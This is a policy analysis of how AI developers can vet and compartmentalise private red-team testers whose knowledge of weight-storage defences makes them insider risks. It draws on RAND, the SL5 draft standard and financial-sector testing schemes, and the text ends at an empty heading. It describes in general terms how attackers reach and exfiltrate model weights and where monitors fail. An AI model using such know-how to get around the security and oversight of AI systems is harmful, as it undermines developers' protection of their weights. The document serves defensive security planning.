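# Vetting Private Red-Team Personnel as an Insider Risk to AI Developers

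## What an outside attack team learns about an AI developer

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would, so that the organisation can find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Developers of advanced AI models hire private firms for this work. When a developer fears an attack by a foreign state, the firm often employs former intelligence operators, since few other people know how states carry out thefts.

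If the testers (the members of the hired team) do their job well, they learn where the developer keeps its most valuable files, who guards them and which defences fail. A thief would pay for this information. An insider here means anyone whose authorised access or knowledge could harm the organisation, so a contractor who has spent three months breaking into a company is one of its best-informed insiders, even if they are not on its payroll. The usual precaution is vetting, which means checking a person's history, ties and conduct before and during the work. How much vetting helps depends on what the testers learn, how long it stays useful, and how it might reach someone hostile.

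### The weights and who might steal them

The most valuable files are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. RAND, a US research organisation, argued for guarding them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training a model is expensive, but running a stolen copy is cheap. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (pieces of words). Those models are old now, but the reasoning still holds. A thief with the weights also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

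RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level to match each. A developer at Security Level 1 can hold off amateurs. One at Security Level 5 (SL5) should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can. RAND places disgruntled employees in the third class, so a state in the fifth can do whatever a disgruntled employee can, for instance by recruiting one. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the fifth class, and that the missing measures might take five years to develop and deploy.

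RAND's urgent recommendations to developers included advanced third-party red-teaming, realistic enough to simulate the attackers in question, and insider-threat programmes, which are organised efforts to prevent and detect harm by trusted people. RAND also recommended giving fewer people access to the weights. These recommendations conflict slightly. A red team adds outsiders to the group that the insider-threat programme has to watch, and a successful test increases the number of people who know how to reach the weights, at least for a while.

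### From the first meeting to the final report

Firms divide tests into stages differently, but a test that imitates a state attacker normally has six, and the testers learn something different at each. How long that knowledge stays useful depends on how fast the developer repairs and rebuilds its systems, so any estimate of its lifetime is a rough guess.

An outside attack team starts learning about the developer during scoping, when the developer and the firm negotiate the targets, the permitted methods and which few employees will know about the test. Before testing starts, the team therefore knows what the developer most fears losing and roughly where it is. Exclusions can be as informative as targets. If the developer asks the team to avoid an old server because it might crash, the team learns that the server is weak. This knowledge may stay useful for a year or more because priorities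 and sites change slowly.

The testers then gather whatever an outsider can find, such as staff names and roles, suppliers, forgotten machines still reachable from the internet, and passwords leaked in earlier breaches. Any thief could collect most of this, so a leak at this stage does the developer less harm than one might think. The testers add to it by picking out the most useful targets. From a thousand employees, they might identify the dozen who administer the storage systems, and the two of those who reply to strangers. That list stays useful until those people change jobs, even if the leaked passwords have been changed.

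To get in, the team may deceive an employee, follow someone through a door or exploit a software flaw. Afterwards it knows which pretext worked and on whom. The person who fell for it may be on guard next time, but the same pretext will probably fool a colleague. If the team used a software flaw that already has a fix, that knowledge is useful only until the developer installs the update, perhaps a matter of days once the testers point it out. RAND distinguishes such flaws from zero-days, which neither the vendor nor the wider security community has yet identified. A zero-day in a common product also works against the vendor's other customers until the vendor repairs it.

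Testers learn the most when they try to move towards the weights. From a first foothold, such as a recruiter's laptop, they look for accounts and connections that lead further in. They learn how the network is laid out, which people or devices hold the cryptographic keys that unlock the weights, and how many of them must agree. They may also find an extra, less secure copy of sensitive data, which RAND lists as a separate attack route. When the testers' log of their actions is compared with the defenders' log of alarms, they learn which actions went undetected and therefore where a thief could work unseen. A real intruder never gets to make that comparison. The developer can write a new alarm rule in an afternoon, but redrawing a network or changing who holds the keys takes months, so a thief with year-old information would still find most things where he expected them.

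The testers must then prove that they could have taken the weights, without taking them. One way is to copy a dummy file that the developer has placed beside the real ones. In doing so, they learn whether a thief could get the weights out. The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) run to terabytes, and RAND considers this size an advantage for the defender because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block. RAND also suggests physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. A tester who has found an unmonitored route out, or a way to send the data slowly in small pieces, knows how a thief could remove the weights, and that knowledge remains valid until the developer changes the route.

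Finally, the team writes a report that puts all of this into one document, in order, with evidence, and in language that an executive can follow. A thief who gets hold of it needs much less skill than the people who wrote it. The report starts to lose value to the thief on the day of delivery, because the developer starts fixing the weaknesses, beginning with the easiest. After six months, the remaining weaknesses are those that the developer lacked the resources to fix or decided to live with, and a patient intelligence service would want those most.

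*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change constantly. This slightly reduces the harm a leaked audit could do. But the paper classes governance and safety culture among the things that change more slowly, and much of what testers know is of this kind, such as who can authorise what, which rules people ignore when they are busy, and who will hold a door for a stranger carrying boxes.

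A tester can also carry this knowledge out in his head. RAND says it concentrates on weights partly because an engineer could memorize a model's architecture, or basic design. Weights are too large to memorize, but a tester could remember a plan for stealing them. When RAND scored the feasibility of various attacks, it counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. By that measure, a tester who passes on what he learned at a single stage has already done damage.

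### Five routes from the tester to the thief

A developer's red-team report could leak to a foreign intelligence service in five ways, which call for different precautions.

The tester may have been hostile from the start. Under human intelligence, RAND lists bribes, extortion, leverage over organisations and candidate placement, in which the attacker gets its own person hired. An intelligence service that cannot place someone with the developer may find it easier to place them with a small contractor. Vetting suits this case better than any other because a background check can find a false degree or an undisclosed employer. But a competent service will have prepared the person's history carefully, so the check is more likely to catch plants whose histories were poorly prepared.

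A tester who was honest when the firm hired her may later be recruited with money or threats, which is harder to guard against. A check before hiring can find at most the things that make a person easy to recruit, such as heavy debts or relatives within reach of a foreign police force. Only checks that continue during the work have a chance of noticing the recruitment itself, and she will still know what she learned after the contract ends.

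A careless tester can expose a client's secrets without meaning any harm, for example by keeping the network plan on a personal laptop or by describing the break-in at a conference and omitting only the client's name. Background checks are a poor guide to carelessness because they mostly look for dishonesty and hostile ties. A record of mishandling secrets would count against a tester, but most careless people have no such record, so rules and training probably do more to prevent these leaks.

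An attacker can also get into a tester's devices or accounts even if she behaves sensibly. A firm that tests several AI developers may hold reports on all of them, which could make it a better target than any one of its clients. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Checking the tester's character does not prevent this, so the developer has to examine the firm's security or have the testers work on machines that the developer controls.

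The firm itself may also come under pressure from an owner, an investor, a large client or a government with power over its offices. Even if every tester passes every check, the managing director could still order the report to be leaked. Vetting helps against this only if it also covers who owns the firm, who pays it and which states can give it orders.

All five routes are worth taking seriously, but the evidence is not enough to rank them by likelihood. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. However, their views on the feasibility of human-intelligence attacks varied widely, and only two were insider-threat specialists.

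### Evaluators and auditors: the new outsiders of 2026

AI developers also let in outside model evaluators, who test how a model behaves, whereas testers attack the developer's networks, buildings or staff. The two are easy to confuse because both jobs can involve hacking. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside assessments of GPT-5 included offensive cybersecurity. Those assessments examined the model's ability to attack a network, whereas a tester would try to attack OpenAI's own. An evaluator who only needs to question a model can often finish the job without learning anything about where the weights are.

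That separation has weakened because evaluators increasingly want to see the controls around a model as well. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR received non-public information from developers about how they used and monitored AI internally. An account of what the monitors miss could also help a human intruder.

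In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months earlier, OpenAI's autonomous AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details had alarmed the field. Anthropic began providing access in October. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could be useful to malicious actors, and gives this as a reason to share it with evaluators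 instead of publishing it.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French report, attributes the rule on architecture to a fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The risk of leaks is a greater worry with a red-team firm that has several AI clients, because it carries knowledge of defences from one client to the next.

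OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the assignment, they may see source code, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), according to an OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce agreed to six weeks from early December, on terms published in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI provides on-site devices, must approve each embedded person, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce does not regard this as employee-like access.

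Critics saw OpenAI's new safety programme as a retreat. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but judged that it did not meet the pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Another complaint, in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), is that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual researchers. This objection is strong for evaluators, because the public relies on their verdict and a company that picks its evaluators can pick lenient ones. It is much weaker for testers, who report to the developer on the developer's own defences. Refusing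 individual testers is a form of vetting, and a developer would be reckless to give up the right to do it.

AI developers will also have external auditors. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and would aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Illinois SB 315 adds a state requirement for audits.

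Auditors can see some of the same information as red teams. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's protection against theft along with its other safety practices, using non-public records and interviews with staff. They point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and penetration testers (specialists who look for ways into a client's systems) under carefully controlled terms. A thorough auditor will probably ask for the latest red-team report, and if the developer agrees, a second outside firm will have a copy.

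## Deciding what each tester needs to know and reach

A developer should decide what each tester will learn before it vets the red team. Deep checks take weeks and intrude on testers' private lives, so a developer that tries to run them on everyone will probably run them badly. It is better to arrange the work so that only a few testers could do serious harm, and to check those few as thoroughly as possible.

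### Grading the role before the person

The developer starts by listing the roles in the test. It then grades each role by how much the developer would lose if the holder passed on everything they knew and misused everything they could reach. That loss depends on how close the role's access comes to the model weights, how long the knowledge stays useful, and whether the holder could do damage alone. The grade is the same whoever holds the role, and the developer uses it to decide how thoroughly to check whether a particular tester is trustworthy.

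A person's rank in the red-team firm is a poor guide to their grade. The partner who signs the contract may not need to see any findings, while the junior employee who formats the final report reads all of them. A developer that grades only the people named in the proposal will also miss the firm's IT administrator, who is not on the team but can probably read the testers' notes if they are stored on the firm's server.

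Some roles are dangerous because of the access they give, even if the people in them know little. A programmer who writes the team's attack tools may never have seen a plan of the developer's network, but his code will run inside it, and he could hide a back door there.

A federal rule, eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, requires the head of each US agency to sort national security positions into three levels by the damage they could cause to national security. Even the Noncritical-Sensitive level covers positions that could cause significant or serious damage. The level determines how deeply investigators look into whoever fills the position. Three publications from 2026 give AI developers similar grading schemes to start from, although each grades something different.

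### Three scales from 2026

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assigns every position in an organisation one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. The paper is an early draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists from AI developers, government and datacentre companies. Under the draft, the developer reviews the levels every year and whenever someone's duties change significantly. It also assigns levels to the staff of outside companies that develop its systems, which is a precedent for putting contractors on the same scale as employees. The draft leaves the exact definitions of the middle tiers to a separate document.

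The grade determines where someone can go. The protected network sits in hardened rooms called Red Zones. Only SenL-5 holders may enter one without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the developer logs what they do. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues consider this requirement particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting people against a sophisticated adversary.

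*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, grades the protection around algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. It sets out five insight security levels (ISLs), each meant to withstand the matching class of attacker from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. It describes what each level would require and leaves the choice of level to the developer.

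A tester's knowledge is more like an insight than like the weights, because he can carry it in his head. The researchers' notes on the expert discussions give a 30-minute call as an example of how people could share an insight. A tester could explain how to reach the weights in about the same time.

The two scales attach these conditions to people:

| Level | Conditions for a person at this SenL, from Thiergart and colleagues | Conditions for people who handle an insight at this ISL, from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues |
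|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring | Confidentiality agreement that explicitly covers insights |
| 2 | Same as SenL-1 | Sharing only with those who need to know; security training; formal exit procedure |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Background screening for relevant roles; spot checks; software that flags unusual behaviour |
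| 4 | Acceptance of two-person approval; notice of travel | Reporting of relationships that could lead to coercion; approval for travel; two-person access; compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in may notice misuse |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent check; nobody working across the top compartments; possibly housing on site |

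The SL and SenL scales both run from 1 to 5, but their levels do not correspond. An organisation that meets SL5 has staff at all five SenL grades, because its receptionist and its weight custodians can reach different things. An ISL describes how a developer guards a particular insight. A tester who will learn an insight guarded at ISL5 needs ISL5 conditions, even for a one-month engagement.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their levels on a literature review, eight interviews and a workshop exercise with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence attacks as the most serious threat. They were firmer about this than RAND's experts were in 2024, but only three of the 20 specialised in such attacks.

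The report's main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information among groups so that no group holds all of it. In its example, a fictional Dr Chen selects training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. In a company with no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the other team's leader sends her a summary that answers her question and omits the recipe. At ISL3, the summary goes through a logged channel and sets off an alert because the two groups have never exchanged anything. At ISL5, she does not know who works on the recipe. A tester who takes over an attack halfway through could work from a similar summary, since he needs a working account but not the details of how a colleague got it.

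*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) grades the kinds of access given to model evaluators. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They distinguish seven kinds: questioning the model, reading its internals, changing its internals, and access to its configuration, its training and evaluation data, the tools and connections around it, and the hardware that runs it. Their Access–Risk Matrix, which has separate rows for training data and evaluation data, compares these with seven risks, such as model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. An eighth column covers the use of the model to cause harm.

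A high rating means the access is a primary means of attack, and the attack would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access helps meaningfully, and low means its help is indirect or limited. Reading a model's internals rates high for theft because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Querying the model rates medium because a thief could use its answers to train an imitation.

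The matrix came out of three online workshops between October and December 2025, and the whole project drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, red teamers and staff of AI developers. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Google has an interest in how much access outsiders get to its models, so a sceptic might expect the ratings to err towards caution. They are still useful as a checklist, but not as measurements.

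Much of the matrix covers things a tester never needs to do, such as probing how a model refuses a request. The row on hardware is more relevant because it comes closest to what testers gain in the later stages of an attack. It rates stolen credentials and lingering access as high, and Hurel and colleagues describe infrastructure access as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. The problem is worse with a tester who has broken in, because he may hold passwords that the developer never issued and does not know to cancel. The same row rates theft as only medium, which seems too low for a tester, whose job is to find a way to the weights.

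The row on evaluation results is also relevant. It rates accidental exposure as high, and according to the paper, such results reveal known vulnerabilities and defences. Red-team reports are meant to reveal the same information. Most of the controls proposed for evaluation results also suit testers, including need-to-know approval, session logs, automatically expiring credentials, time limits on access and personnel screening.

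A developer can use the matrix to help list what each role could reach, the ISLs to judge how tightly to guard what the role learns, and the SenL grades to turn the result into conditions for a person. But it should adjust the SenL grades for outsiders. In the draft standard, SenL-5 brings both the deepest checks and the right to enter a Red Zone without an escort. A tester may need those checks because of what he will know, but the developer has no reason to let him enter unescorted. The SenL-3 limit on second jobs also needs rewriting, since a red-team firm normally has other clients. A ban of a year or so on working for rival AI developers might work instead.

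### What a test loses when testers know less

Limiting what testers learn can make the test less like a real attack. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar conflict for evaluators, where deeper access allows a more rigorous evaluation but carries a greater security risk. The effect on a test's realism depends on whether the developer withholds information or prevents testers from finding it. Withholding the network plan makes the test slower but more realistic, because a foreign intelligence service would not be briefed either. Forbidding testers to follow up something they have discovered makes the test less realistic, because a thief would follow it up.

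Slowness is a serious drawback because a hired team has little time. Thiergart and colleagues describe the adversary for SL5 as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Twelve testers working for three months provide three person-years of work. A developer can close part of this gap by telling the testers what a state would have spent years finding out. With or without this help, the test will be only partly realistic, so the developer has to decide which defences it most wants to check.

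The most useful precaution is probably to give testers only one target, a dummy file of worthless numbers. The file should match the real weights in size and format, because a smaller file might get through a limit on outgoing data that would stop the weights. It should also be kept in a separate store with the same protections, so that a tester who finds it doesn't also find the real weights.

A thief might take the real weights from the machines that load them every day to answer users' questions. Testers can't try this route with a dummy, because no machine loads it. The developer can solve this by making the target a real but outdated model and keeping it running.

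It could also let the testers attack a replica of the whole site. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft standard's authors, the SL5 team is working with frontier AI developers to build prototypes of mock SL5 datacentres. The team aims to make SL5 achievable, but testers could also attack such a replica without entering the real site. They would still learn of any design faults the replica shares with the real site, and they would miss faults that come from daily use, such as a bored guard or a forgotten cable.

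If a dummy is impractical, the developer can tell the testers to stop once they hold an account or key that should give access to the real weights. This leaves the last defence untested, and the developer's engineers may insist that it would have held. They could be right, because under the draft standard a tester who has captured one custodian's account still lacks the second approval. To find out, the developer can have its own custodians try the last step from the position the testers reached, without telling the testers whether it worked.

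Giving each stage to a separate team does the most to stop any one tester from learning the full route, but it also makes the test the least realistic. One pair gets into the network, a second starts from an equivalent account and moves inwards, and a third starts beside the target. A state may divide up the work too, but its attackers can share what they learn. Suppose a tester chats with a storage engineer at the door in March. If he were still on the job in May, he might recognise her name on a locked folder, but his replacement will not. A coordinator who sees all the findings can pass on individual facts, as the team leader did for Dr Chen, but this helps only if someone notices that the fact matters.

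Brass-Gershovich and colleagues face the same difficulty. At ISL4, they want independent assessors to probe each compartment and look for work processes that cross between compartments, which requires knowing something about both sides. At ISL5, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, so a red team allowed to test the whole organisation would break that rule if it got into more than one of them. The developer could hire a different firm for each compartment so that no single compromised firm could reveal everything, but more people and computers would then hold some of its secrets.

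Escorting testers from the start would defeat the purpose of a break-in test, so the developer can wait until they are inside to apply the escort rule. The testers approach the building unescorted and try to get past the guards and the interlocking doors that the draft standard requires at every Red Zone entrance. If they succeed, the entry test ends, and a SenL-5 employee waiting inside stays with them from then on. The developer has to authorise this exception in writing, because the testers will have briefly been unescorted in a place where no outsider may be alone. The main drawback is the staff time required, since two authorised people have to be present throughout and they are likely to be among the developer's busiest.

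Escorts would affect network testers as well. Thiergart and colleagues would isolate the protected network from outside networks and allow connections to it only from inside Red Zones. At that level, testers would do much of the later work inside the building, with an escort watching the screen. These conditions simulate an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service reasonably well, but not a remote hacker.

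Two-person rules cause delays. A tester who has to wait for approval at night may lose a connection that a spy would have used at once. The developer can approve routine steps in advance and require a second person only for a few actions, such as copying data, switching off an alarm or opening a store of keys. That second person should come from the developer, since two colleagues from the same firm may cover for each other. The US government guidance that the draft standard builds on also suggests rotating the people who give approval, to make collusion harder.

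When testers use developer-owned machines, their notes, screenshots and captured passwords stay away from the firm's server and its IT administrator. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow only company-managed devices for work on insights at ISL3 or above. This rule deprives testers of some of their usual tools, and defenders may recognise a company laptop on the network. As one compromise, the developer can let the firm gather public information on its own machines, then switch the testers to developer-owned machines that the defenders do not know about.

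Testers' tools are a harder problem close to the weights. The draft standard allows only code that the developer has tested and signed to run in the enclaves that hold the weights. But if testers manage to run an unsigned program there, they have already found a serious fault and can stop.

Session logs interfere least with the attack, although testers may be more cautious if they know someone is recording every keystroke. But a thief could follow a complete log step by step, so the developer should store each stage's log separately, keep all the logs from the defenders until the test ends, and decide at the outset when to delete them.

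A log cannot show what a tester later tells someone from memory. To trace such leaks, a developer could adapt a technique that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at ISL4, which is to plant a different false detail in each copy of a secret. Each pair's briefing might mention a different nonexistent server. If one of the names turns up elsewhere, the developer knows which pair to question first. The testers should have no reason to act on the detail, or they will waste days looking for the server.

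Someone still has to know the full route. The obvious choice is a small group inside the developer, perhaps three or four people, who know about the test and combine the findings from each stage. Keeping the test secret from everyone else makes it more realistic, because guards and analysts behave as they normally would. The group must also be able to stop the test at any hour, for instance if a guard calls the police.

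In the strictest version, only this group sees the full route, and no tester does. But the developer hired the testers for their experience of how states attack, and if none of them sees the full route, nobody with that experience can say which weakness a state would exploit first. A developer that wants this advice has to trust a few testers with the full route.

### An illustrative team of twelve

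In this fictional example, a red-team firm sends twelve testers for three months. They share a chat channel and a folder of notes, and meet every morning to compare progress. By the end, all twelve know how to get from the street to the weights, so they all belong at SenL-5, though another developer might grade the team differently. The developer and the firm then reorganise the work so that only three people learn the full route.

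| Role | Testers | What they learn | Grade | Checks and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test lead | 1 | The full route | SenL-5 | Disclosure form, interviews, close monitoring, restrictions after the contract |
| Deputy, who runs the handovers | 1 | The full route | SenL-5 | As for the test lead |
| Report writer | 1 | The full route | SenL-5 | As for the test lead; writes only on the developer's premises |
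| Network testers | 2 | The way from an ordinary account to the edge of the protected network | SenL-4 | Disclosure form, interviews, notice of travel, second approval for risky steps |
| Final-stage testers | 2 | The way from that edge to the dummy weights, and out again | SenL-4 | As for the network testers |
| Entry testers | 2 | Which doors and which cover stories work | SenL-3 | Disclosure form, reporting of foreign contacts, no work for rival developers |
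| Tool builder | 1 | Which software the tools must attack | SenL-3 | As for the entry testers; the developer reads and signs the code |
| Researchers | 2 | Public information, and the shortlist of staff to target | SenL-2 | Disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, account audits |

Every tester who enters a Red Zone has an escort, including the three at SenL-5.

The researchers give their shortlist to the deputy, which ends their part in the test. The entry testers use the shortlist to capture a recruiter's account. The deputy then asks the small group inside the developer for a new account with the same rights, and the network testers start from that one without learning whose account was captured or how. The final-stage testers start from a machine that the inside group has prepared, and they target the dummy. The morning meetings stop. Each pair has its own channel and its own folder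 on a developer-owned machine, and only the lead, the deputy and the report writer can open the combined notes.

Three people are needed because nobody may open the combined notes alone, and a third allows the work to continue when someone is ill. The tool builder would belong at SenL-4 if his code ran unchecked, because a hidden back door could do as much harm as a leak of what the network testers know. The code review brings him down to SenL-3. An engineer from the inside group should do the review, since a reviewer on the defending side would learn what attack to expect.

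Seven of the twelve still need interviews, because the draft standard requires them at both SenL-4 and SenL-5. The reorganisation has reduced the number at the top grade from twelve to three, but testers who work near the weights remain a considerable risk. A spy who wants the full route now has to recruit one of the three top-grade testers, or an entry tester, a network tester and a final-stage tester. A single pair's knowledge would still be worth buying, but the full route should be less likely to leak. How much less likely depends on how easily each tester could be recruited.

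The arrangement could break down in ordinary ways. Twelve colleagues in the same hotel will talk over dinner, and a network tester who notices that his account can open job applications will guess that it copies a recruiter's account. The firm can tell the pairs not to discuss the work, but the developer has few ways to check whether they comply.

A tester's grade can change during the test. If a network tester comes across the real weights, his grade rises, and the developer should suspend his access until it has completed the extra checks. Routine rescreening would come too late, because this test lasts three months and Thiergart and colleagues set rescreening at every 18 months for SenL-1 and every 13 months for SenL-5.

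The developer might also consider replacing the twelve testers with four versatile people who could carry out every stage themselves. All four would know the full route, but nobody else would know any part of it, and they would notice connections between stages that separate pairs miss. If the work divides evenly, they would need nine months instead of three. Few groups of four can pick locks, deceive staff and attack storage systems equally well. But if the firm has such people and the developer can wait, the smaller team is probably the better choice, since four people are few enough to check thoroughly.

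## What established testing schemes require of private testers

After deciding what each tester may learn, an AI developer still has to decide whom to hire. Regulators in other industries have dealt with this question for years because they let private teams attack banks, government networks and nuclear plants. Most of their rules concern a tester's skill, and far fewer concern whether he can be trusted with what he finds.

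The most detailed rules cover finance in the European Union. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the security of financial companies' computer systems, requires the most important of these companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers attack live systems with the methods of real intruders. Article 27 of the act specifies who may do the testing, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds numerical requirements. The Commission modelled it on TIBER-EU, an existing European framework for such tests. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) advises banks on choosing a firm.

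British financial regulators have run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* is the scheme's guide for participants. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme for firms that test government systems. In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers with simulated weapons try to fight their way into a nuclear plant.

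### Proof of skill

The European Commission requires a red team testing a bank to have a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and the firm must supply five references. The team's skills must range from writing software that exploits flaws to deceiving staff and getting into buildings. A separate provider, which studies who might attack the bank and how, needs only three references.

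Some of the firms that AI developers most want to hire would struggle to meet these numbers. A former intelligence operator may have spent ten years breaking into foreign networks but be unable to name any of them. A firm he founds with two colleagues from the same service may have no references. In exceptional circumstances, the regulation allows a bank to hire a firm that misses some of the requirements, provided the bank takes measures to offset the risk and records them. An AI developer considering such a firm could first pay it to attack a harmless system and judge the result.

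Certificates are easier to produce than references, and the schemes differ in how much weight they give them. DORA accepts testers who hold a certificate from an accreditation body in an EU country or who follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework, according to the text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*. This choice is odd because a bank needs both evidence of ability, which a certificate provides, and a promise to behave well, which a code of conduct provides.

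The European Central Bank is wary of certificates. Some exams are entirely multiple choice, and candidates may find the answers online. If nobody supervises the exam, a colleague can help. Some certificates last for life, so the holder may have passed an easier exam years ago. The guidance therefore recommends no particular certificate and advises banks to question the testers directly about what they know.

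The British schemes rely more heavily on qualifications. Under CBEST, the Bank of England requires the testing firm to hold a special accreditation from CREST, an industry body that accredits firms and examines individuals. The firm's day-to-day contacts include a CREST Certified Simulated Attack Manager. For CHECK, the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, at Principal level or above for team leaders and at Practitioner level for other members. A firm applying to join CHECK must also supply two recent test reports written by its proposed leader, according to *The CHECK Scheme and Professional Titles* (2025), a guide from The Cyber Scheme, one of the exam providers. Such reports are probably better evidence than an exam because they come from work for a real client.

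CREST warns that passing one of its exams "merely demonstrates technical competence" and does not replace the other requirements for CHECK testers. An intelligence service trying to place someone in a red-team firm would presumably choose a good hacker, who could study for the exam and might have better references than honest colleagues.

### Proof of character

DORA requires testers to be "of the highest suitability and reputability". The delegated regulation specifies how many years of experience testers need but lists no background check, so a firm could meet every numerical requirement without anyone looking up a tester's criminal record.

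To fill this gap, the European Central Bank advises testing firms to check their testers' backgrounds before employing them, as far as national law allows. A clause in the sample contract requires the firm to have a process for ensuring that its employees have an outstanding reputation and have never been involved in crime relevant to their work. The firm must also be willing to show the bank hiring it how this process operates. That is useful, but it doesn't show the bank what the firm found about a particular tester.

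When testers bring in an outside programmer or a specialist in one kind of system, the guidance waives the usual experience requirement but sensibly still requires a background check. The tool builder in the fictional team of twelve would fall under this rule. The bank and the financial authority must also agree to any change in the team, so a firm cannot win the contract with its most trusted people and then send others.

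These checks have two weaknesses. They take place before employment, so they cannot reveal whether an outsider has recruited a tester since he was hired. The firm also checks its own staff and loses income when someone fails, so a small firm with only one cloud storage specialist will be reluctant to find anything bad about him.

Under CHECK, the government decides whether to clear a tester, not the employer. The NCSC requires every team leader and member to hold at least Security Check (SC) clearance, and customers can demand a higher level. *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the government's guidance for applicants, lists SC as one of five main levels. Of the civilian requirements described here, the SC requirement is the strictest for the testers themselves.

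However, the standard does not list a clearance among the conditions for a firm's IT administrators or for its technical lead, whom it makes accountable for the quality of the firm's reports. Customers may separately insist on clearances for these people. If they don't, someone without a clearance could read findings that a cleared tester collected.

At US nuclear plants, mock attackers work with details of the defences that federal law protects as Safeguards Information. People who handle it ordinarily need a work-related reason, an FBI criminal-records check and a background check that finds them trustworthy. These requirements depend on access to the information, so they apply to office workers as well as mock attackers. AI developers would do well to base their checks on access too, because this matches the advice to grade a role by what its holder will know.

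Suppose a tester has six years' experience, two respected certificates and five satisfied bank clients, but owes a large sum to an illegal lender. She would meet every skill requirement in the EU regulation. A search of criminal records would find nothing, because she has committed no crime. Government vetting would be more likely to find the debt, since an SC investigation normally looks at a person's finances, but investigators might still miss a loan that no bank has recorded.

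A trustworthy tester can work for a firm with poor security. DORA therefore requires an independent assurance or audit report on how the firm manages the risks of testing, including how it protects the bank's confidential information. The NCSC requires Cyber Essentials Plus, a UK government-backed certificate of basic security, for every system on which a CHECK firm stores or processes information about its customers' tests. Basic security keeps out most criminals, but it would probably not keep out the intelligence service of a large state.

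### Independence and the Wackenhut dispute

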